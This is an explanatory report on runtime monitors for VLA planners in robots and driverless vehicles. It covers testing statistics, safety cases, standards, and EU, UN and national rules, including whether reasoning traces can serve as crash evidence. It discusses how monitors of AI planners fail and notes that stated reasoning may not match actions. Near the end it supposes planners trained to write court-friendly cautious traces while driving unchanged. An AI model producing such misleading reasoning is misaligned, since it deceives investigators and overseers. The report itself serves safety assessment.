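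In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor on a real two-armed robot that packed reels into a box. The robot had 18 failures in 40 trials. The monitor detected 15 of them, and the robot recovered from 13 and completed 35 trials. The 95% interval for the detection rate is 59% to 96%. The robot made no false recovery attempts, but with 40 trials the true rate could be as high as 7% per trial. The researchers did not run the robot without the monitor, so the number of trials the monitor saved is uncertain.

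### Overlapping plans and doubtful labels

The calculation of 299 failures assumes that they are independent. At ten plans a second, an hour of driving contains 36,000 plans, but successive plans respond to almost the same scene. A standard correction for such clusters is

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)·ρ]

Here *m* is the number of plans per situation and ρ is the correlation between the monitor's results within a situation. If the situation changes every ten seconds, *m* is 100. With a ρ of 0.9, the 36,000 plans provide as much evidence as about 400 independent ones.

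The right value of ρ depends on what causes the errors. In Yu and colleagues' test, requiring two alarms in a row cut the small Qwen judge's false alarms from 16 to 2. Fully independent errors would have left about 4, so much of the judge's error seems to be random noise, which repeated checks can average out. An error caused by glare on a camera would recur for as long as the glare lasted.

Test scenes can overlap too. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' main test used 481 variants of ten basic tasks for each VLA. When the researchers accounted for this overlap, the confidence interval for the basic monitor's cost became 2.3 times as wide, about the width they would have got from a fifth as many independent runs.

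Human labels add more uncertainty. A second annotator checked ten of Yu and colleagues' 150 plans and agreed on safety every time, but that result is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70%. Among the candidates for the hazardous set, the annotators agreed on safety in 17 of 18 cases and on whether the path matched the reasoning in 14 of 18.

Small labelling errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 plans are unsafe, and annotators wrongly mark 1% of the safe ones as unsafe. The "unsafe" set then contains 100 unsafe plans and 999 safe ones, and a perfect monitor would appear to catch only 9% of the set. In a test with 299 failures, a single wrong label could make a perfect monitor fail the test.

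### When the planner changes

A test result applies only to the monitor and planner version tested. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) used 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real robot arms. They trained a monitor on ten runs of one task, then switched without warning to another task, for which the robot used a separately trained version of the same VLA. The monitor's average ROC-AUC fell from 62 to 54, where 50 is guessing, though for π0 it stayed at 58. Each switch changed both the task and the VLA version, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of a model update.

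Changing the alarm threshold cannot repair this kind of damage. If a failing run scores 0.4 and a good run scores 0.6, any threshold low enough to catch the failure also flags the good run, so the monitor has to learn to rank the runs differently.

Jadhav and colleagues' method does this by refitting the monitor's last layer after every run, once the robot knows whether it succeeded. This monitor averaged 66 after the switch, but it took time to improve. In the first ten runs after a switch, it scored 53, the same as the unchanged monitor and hardly better than guessing. In runs 21 to 30, it scored 71, compared with 51 for the unchanged monitor. Before the switch, when nothing had changed, continual learning lowered the score to 56, compared with 62 for the unchanged monitor.

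The method depends on knowing how each run ended. If an alarm stops the robot, nobody finds out whether the run would have failed. Jadhav and colleagues tested the monitor only on recordings, where it could not interrupt a run. A monitor that changes after every run also soon becomes different from the version that passed the original tests.

### Tests that would provide better evidence

**Fault injection** produces failures on demand. Testers insert a known fault, such as a frozen camera image or a false "road is clear" in the reasoning trace, and count how often the monitor responds. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test in which researchers fed wrong high-level commands to a simulated car on a motorway. Conventional safety checks did not detect these faults, because a car can keep a safe distance from everyone and still make its task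 impossible, for example by ending up in a lane from which it can't reach its exit. A monitor that predicted the consequences of each command improved the success rate, but the result also depended on a good fallback.

Injecting faults makes it easy to collect 299 failures, but these test the monitor only on the kinds of fault that testers thought to inject. If those kinds cause 60% of real failures and the monitor misses all the others, it could detect every failure in the test and still miss 40% of real failures.

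**Closed-loop simulation** can show whether the response to an alarm helps. Researchers can restore a saved state and run the same moment with and without the alarm, which is impossible on a road. The result depends on how realistically the simulator models sensors and other road users. The simulation must also keep running while the monitor computes. Otherwise, a monitor that takes 3.75 seconds will look as good as an instant one.

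**Silent operation**, often called shadow mode, means running the monitor in real vehicles or robots without acting on its alarms. This is the most direct way to measure false alarms in normal use. If a monitor raises no false alarms in 300 hours of varied driving, we can be about 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below one per 100 hours. A fleet of 100 cars could collect those hours in an afternoon.

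Missed detections are much harder to measure this way. If the planner makes a dangerous error once every 10,000 hours, 100 cars driving ten hours a day would need about eight years to record 299 of them. With one unsafe plan in 10,000 and a monitor that catches 78%, only about one in 36,000 of the plans that raise no alarm is unsafe, so reviewers checking a random sample of those plans would find almost no misses. If a safety driver takes over, someone also has to judge what the car would have done. Silent operation can't test the fallback either, because the fallback never runs.

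**Scheduled recalibration** deals with gradual changes such as new surroundings or worn grippers. Engineers collect fresh runs at set intervals and after every update, measure the monitor's errors again, and reset its threshold or retrain it. Between those dates, they have no direct evidence that the last measurements still hold. A new planner may make new kinds of error, so the count towards 299 has to start again. Engineers can rerun injected faults and simulated scenes on each new version, but they can't repeat hours of silent driving with the old planner in the same way.

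## What do safety standards and regulators require?

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Test results alone don't make a machine acceptable, so someone has to argue from them to a conclusion about safety, in a form that lets others look for weak points.

### A short safety case

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle with a VLA such as Alpamayo as its planner. The shuttle stays on mapped streets in one district, in daylight and dry weather, at up to 30 km/h. A separate monitor checks every planned path against lidar data and brakes if the path would hit something. A second monitor compares the planner's reasoning trace with the path and can only slow the shuttle down.

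The company claims that the shuttle will carry out a path into a person or vehicle at most once in 100,000 hours. It supports this with five smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The planner proposes such a path at most once in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours of silent operation in the district without one |
| The lidar check catches at least 99% of these paths | 299 injected failures without a miss |
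| After an alarm, the shuttle stops before it reaches the obstacle | Braking tests on a track, with a full load |
| Stopping is safe on these streets | A survey of the route and its traffic |
| The software and the streets stay as they were in the tests | Version records, and new tests after every change |

The argument connecting them is a multiplication: 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000. The first two pieces of evidence each give 95% confidence, so the company can be at least 90% confident that both claims hold.

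The safety case does not rely on the monitor that reads the trace. The company is wise to treat this monitor as an extra safeguard, because the best monitor of this kind would have missed most of the unsafe paths on DriveAlignBench. The shuttle still has to tolerate the monitor's false alarms.

The assumption most likely to fail, which the table doesn't state, is that the injected failures resemble the real ones. Suppose the injected kinds make up 90% of the planner's real errors, and the lidar check catches only half of the rest, for example because steam from a drain confuses both sensors. The check then catches 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 94.1% of dangerous paths. The remaining 5.9% would put the shuttle on a collision course about once in 17,000 hours, six times the claimed rate. The injection tests can't reveal this, so the company would have to find the missing kinds of error in records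 from daily service.

### Patterns from SimLingo

Writing a safety case from scratch is laborious, so engineers reuse argument templates called patterns. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents two patterns developed from SimLingo, a driving model that uses a camera and accepts instructions in plain language. The paper focuses mainly on passengers who give dangerous instructions, such as telling the car to reverse when someone is behind it.

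RAISE, a method from Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, starts with the hazard analysis that carmakers already use. The analyst lists what the car has to do and the situations it will meet, works out what happens if a function fails in each situation, and rates how severe, likely and controllable the result would be. The analysis of SimLingo covers five functions, including reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing. RAISE adds "safe events", which describe what should happen when an instruction is safe.

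One pattern is used to argue that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other to argue that it accepts safe ones. Each divides its claim by situation until every part is small enough to support with evidence. Both are needed because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first pattern. The paper gives a narrower reason for the second, that a car that ignores safe instructions collects penalty points in the simulator.

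The safety case's top claim, that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, is limited to the CARLA simulator, so even a complete argument would not extend to real roads. The paper describes no experiment that measures how often SimLingo rejects a dangerous instruction. RAISE searches the system's existing documents for evidence, and where there is none, the safety case only identifies what still needs testing. Dividing the claim into nine situations works only if they cover every situation that matters, including combinations such as overtaking at an intersection.

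Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues leave ambiguous and hostile instructions, conflicting sensor inputs and uncertainty to future work. Neither pattern includes a runtime monitor or a claim that the car's stated reasoning matches its path. The shuttle's safety case would also need a pattern for arguing that something outside the planner blocks dangerous paths the planner proposes.

### Five standards and one hidden lorry

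Technical standards are agreed methods that companies follow voluntarily, or because a law or contract refers to them. The example of the hidden lorry shows how five of them apply. Low sun hid the lorry from the planner's cameras, and the planner wrote that the left lane was clear and steered into that lane.

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning vehicle electronics, but here the camera and computer worked as designed and the model drew a wrong conclusion from a poor image. The standard also calls for engineers to trace each safety requirement to the software that implements it, and nobody can identify the weights that implement "do not invent a clear lane". The standard fits the monitor better because it allows engineers to divide a strict requirement between two components that are sufficiently independent. A simple lidar check could therefore take on most of the requirement.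 It would be hard to argue that a second language model using the same camera images was sufficiently independent.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, from the limits of a sensor or algorithm or from foreseeable misuse. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, test the system under them, and try to reduce the number of unknown dangerous conditions. The lorry case fits this description. But with a language model, a trigger can also be a sentence, like the false "road is clear" that made Alpamayo 1.5 hit simulated pedestrians. Engineers can't test sentences across a range as they can sun angles, because sentences have no comparable scale.

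ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts this work to AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for both the training data and the model, and calls for an argument that the result is safe. A carmaker could use it to find that its own footage contains too few lorries in low sun. But a language model also learns from web text and images that another company collected, which the carmaker usually can't inspect.

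UL 4600 is built around the safety case and sets no pass mark for driving. The company must argue that its vehicle is safe, have the argument independently assessed, and track measurements that would show if a claim stopped being true. For the shuttle, one such measurement could be how often the lidar check blocks a path when the planner's trace describes the lane as clear. The standard does not depend on a particular technology, so it can in principle cover a language-model planner. The evidence is hard to judge, because an assessor can conclude from a fluent trace that the planner understood the scene even though the text had little effect on the path.

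The lorry is outside the scope of ISO 10218:2025, which covers industrial robots and the cells they work in. The standard assumes that the company installing a robot knows its task and can assess the risks beforehand, but a language-model planner can choose a new task during operation. If the robot picks up a knife instead of a sponge, a contact force that was acceptable with the sponge may injure someone. The standard's speed limits, separation distances and protective stops are easier to apply to robots with these planners because they work whatever the planner chooses.

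The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 gives guidance on machine learning in safety functions. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, describes it as the first basis for developing and controlling safety functions that use machine learning. As a technical report, it sets no requirements. None of the five standards requires a machine to check its planner's written reasoning.

### Robots in the European Union

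The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, manufacturers work under the 2006 directive that it replaces. The Regulation covers factory arms and warehouse robots. It excludes motor vehicles, machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, and some household appliances, so whether it covers a kitchen robot may depend on the robot's electrical design.

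The Regulation requires a third party to assess any component with "self-evolving behaviour" that performs a safety function through machine learning, according to a European Parliament summary. A safety function protects against a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. Stopping the robot when a person comes near is a safety function, but choosing which box to fetch normally is not. A learned monitor could therefore need a stricter assessment than the planner it supervises. A fixed rule that compares a lidar distance with the stopping distance would fall outside this category, though other categories might still apply.

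The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", but its references to a "learning phase" and an "intended evolution" suggest the term means a machine that keeps learning after sale. On that reading, the category would include the monitor from Jadhav and colleagues, which refits itself after every run, but not a probe with fixed weights, like SAFE. Intertek (2025), a certification company that earns money from assessments, argues that the category covers most machine-learning components because training is itself a form of evolution whose results appear during operation. Intertek's reading is not binding, but a manufacturer that relied on the narrower one would still be taking a legal risk.

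For self-evolving machines that work with some autonomy, the Machinery Regulation sets three requirements that matter here:

- The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. An external check can enforce the space, but the task is hard to define for a planner that accepts any instruction.
- The machine must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for a year.
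- People must be able to correct the machine at all times in order to keep it safe.

Another provision, on ergonomics, bears more directly on the reasoning trace. Where relevant, such a machine must communicate its planned actions to operators, including "what it is going to do and why", in a way they can understand. The provision contains no test of whether the stated reason is the real one, so a robot that chose its action first and then wrote a plausible explanation could satisfy it as well as a robot whose action followed from the explanation. The Regulation's rules on control systems don't require a planner to check its own reasoning, or a monitor to read it.

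### The postponed AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes further duties on high-risk AI, which includes many safety components in products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, changed when these duties begin and how the Act treats machinery. For AI in products that remain fully under the Act, the duties now begin on 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

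The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply directly to robots under the Machinery Regulation. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, logs, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The high-risk duties don't apply directly to motor vehicles either, because motor vehicles were already on the list of products that the EU regulates mainly through their own laws.

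EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that harmonised standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation are not yet available. A manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard can presume that the product meets the law. Until such standards exist, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act, but these have also been delayed, which the Omnibus gives as a reason for the postponement.

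The Omnibus also clarifies that AI counts as a safety component under the AI Act if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that solely optimises performance or adds convenience doesn't count. A company might sell the same failure-detecting probe as a way to save time on failed grasps or as protection for people around the robot, but only the second use would clearly be a safety function. Most published probes were trained to predict whether a task would fail, which supports the first description better.

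### Cars under the new UN rules

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The forum belongs to the UN Economic Commission for Europe, but it also includes countries from other continents.

The UN rules for self-driving cars exist in two versions because they come under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement, under which countries that apply the regulation accept each other's approvals. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected the regulation to enter into force in January 2027. A parallel Global Technical Regulation, No. 26, belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China, which aren't part of the 1958 agreement. A country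 that votes for a regulation under the 1998 agreement has to consider it in its own rule-making process, but doesn't have to adopt it.

Both versions require a manufacturer to run a safety management system, make a safety case, and monitor its vehicles in service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this approach with a single numerical limit on performance. Japan's representative explained at a March 2026 meeting that the drafts relied less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a summary in the database GlobalAutoRegs. Evidence can come from simulation, test tracks and real roads.

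This suits a learned planner, because no fixed list of test scenes could cover every situation it will meet. It also shifts much of the burden to the safety case's assessors, who would have to notice that the shuttle's evidence depends on which failures were injected and decide whether 299 are enough. According to GlobalAutoRegs, European Commission papers from October 2026 list the suitability of safety-case tests and the generation of evidence among the points that need further work.

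The requirement to monitor vehicles in service could expose the shuttle's weakest assumption. Manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A collision would reveal a kind of error that nobody had injected. The company would find that error earlier and without injury only if it recorded and reviewed cases where the lidar check blocked a path in time.

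Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy, calls the approach technology neutral in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). This means the same rules apply whether or not a car writes out its reasoning. A company may use a reasoning monitor as part of its safety case, but the approach gives it no particular reason to have one and doesn't set a standard for how good it must be.

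### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

The United States has long let manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, without approval before sale. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, collects reports of certain crashes with automated driving systems under an order it issued in 2021 and amended in 2025. In January 2025, it proposed a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would review companies' safety cases. If a car has a crash recorder, a separate federal rule specifies what the recorder must store, mainly data such as speed and braking.

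Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a vehicle before it may legally drive itself. The Act's safety principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act also lets the government demand safety information from companies after authorisation, and it creates inspectors to investigate incidents. Much of the detail depends on later regulations, and the government has planned to complete the system in the second half of 2027.

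China has concentrated on data recording. A mandatory national standard, GB 44497-2024, has applied to new types of vehicle with automated driving since January 2026. It specifies which data these vehicles must store about the driving system and the vehicle's surroundings, so that investigators can reconstruct an event.

These national measures regulate the vehicle's behaviour, the company's conduct or the recorded data, but none requires a planner to monitor its own reasoning.

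### Can a reasoning trace serve as evidence after a crash?

Suppose the car hits the hidden lorry, and its memory contains the sentence "change to the left lane because it is clear". This sentence has one advantage over a human driver's statement: the planner generated it before the crash, so the outcome could not have influenced it. It proves that the model produced this text at that moment, but not that the text caused the lane change.

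An omission from a trace is even weaker evidence, because the planner may have reacted to a pedestrian that the trace doesn't mention. Foutter and colleagues' planner reacted to some hazards it didn't report. Investigators also can't simply rerun the planner and ask it for a reason, because Alpamayo 1's explanations often changed with the random numbers used to generate them.

Camera images make a trace much more informative because investigators can check whether the sentence in it was true. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an April 2026 proposal to require images in the recording under the UN rules, from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after. If the images show the lorry clearly, the evidence points to an error in the model. If glare hides the lorry, the evidence points to the sensors and the decision to rely on them.

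Investigators could test whether the text affected the planned path if the car also stored its other inputs, the random numbers, the path itself and the exact version of the software. They could first rerun the planner to confirm that it produces the same path, then replace "it is clear" with "a lorry has stopped there" and generate the path again. If the new path kept the car in its lane, the text had some influence, and the false sentence probably contributed to the crash. If the path didn't change, the images were probably enough to produce it. This applies the overwriting test for faithfulness to a single event, and the same doubt remains because the model might never write the inserted text.

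The text and the paths take little storage. A sentence takes about 100 bytes, and 64 pairs of numbers take 512 bytes at four bytes per number. At ten plans a second, 14 seconds of both take less than 90 kilobytes, far less than the images need. Recording the monitors' scores and alarms would add little data and would show whether a monitor gave a warning and how the car responded.

An injured person may still be unable to obtain the record, even if it is complete. The Machinery Regulation requires decision data to be kept for only a year, and exclusively so that manufacturers can demonstrate compliance to an authority that requests it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is more useful to a claimant because it allows a court to order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The directive covers products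 sold after 9 December 2026, including software.

Traces could also become less reliable as evidence if developers train planners to write cautious sentences that would look good in court after a crash, without changing how the cars drive. Other developers could ship planners that write no reasoning at all. Alpamayo 2 Edge already omits its reasoning for some plans, and a planner distilled only from trajectories would have no traces to store. A duty to record reasoning would therefore apply only to cars that produce it, and might encourage manufacturers to build cars that don't.
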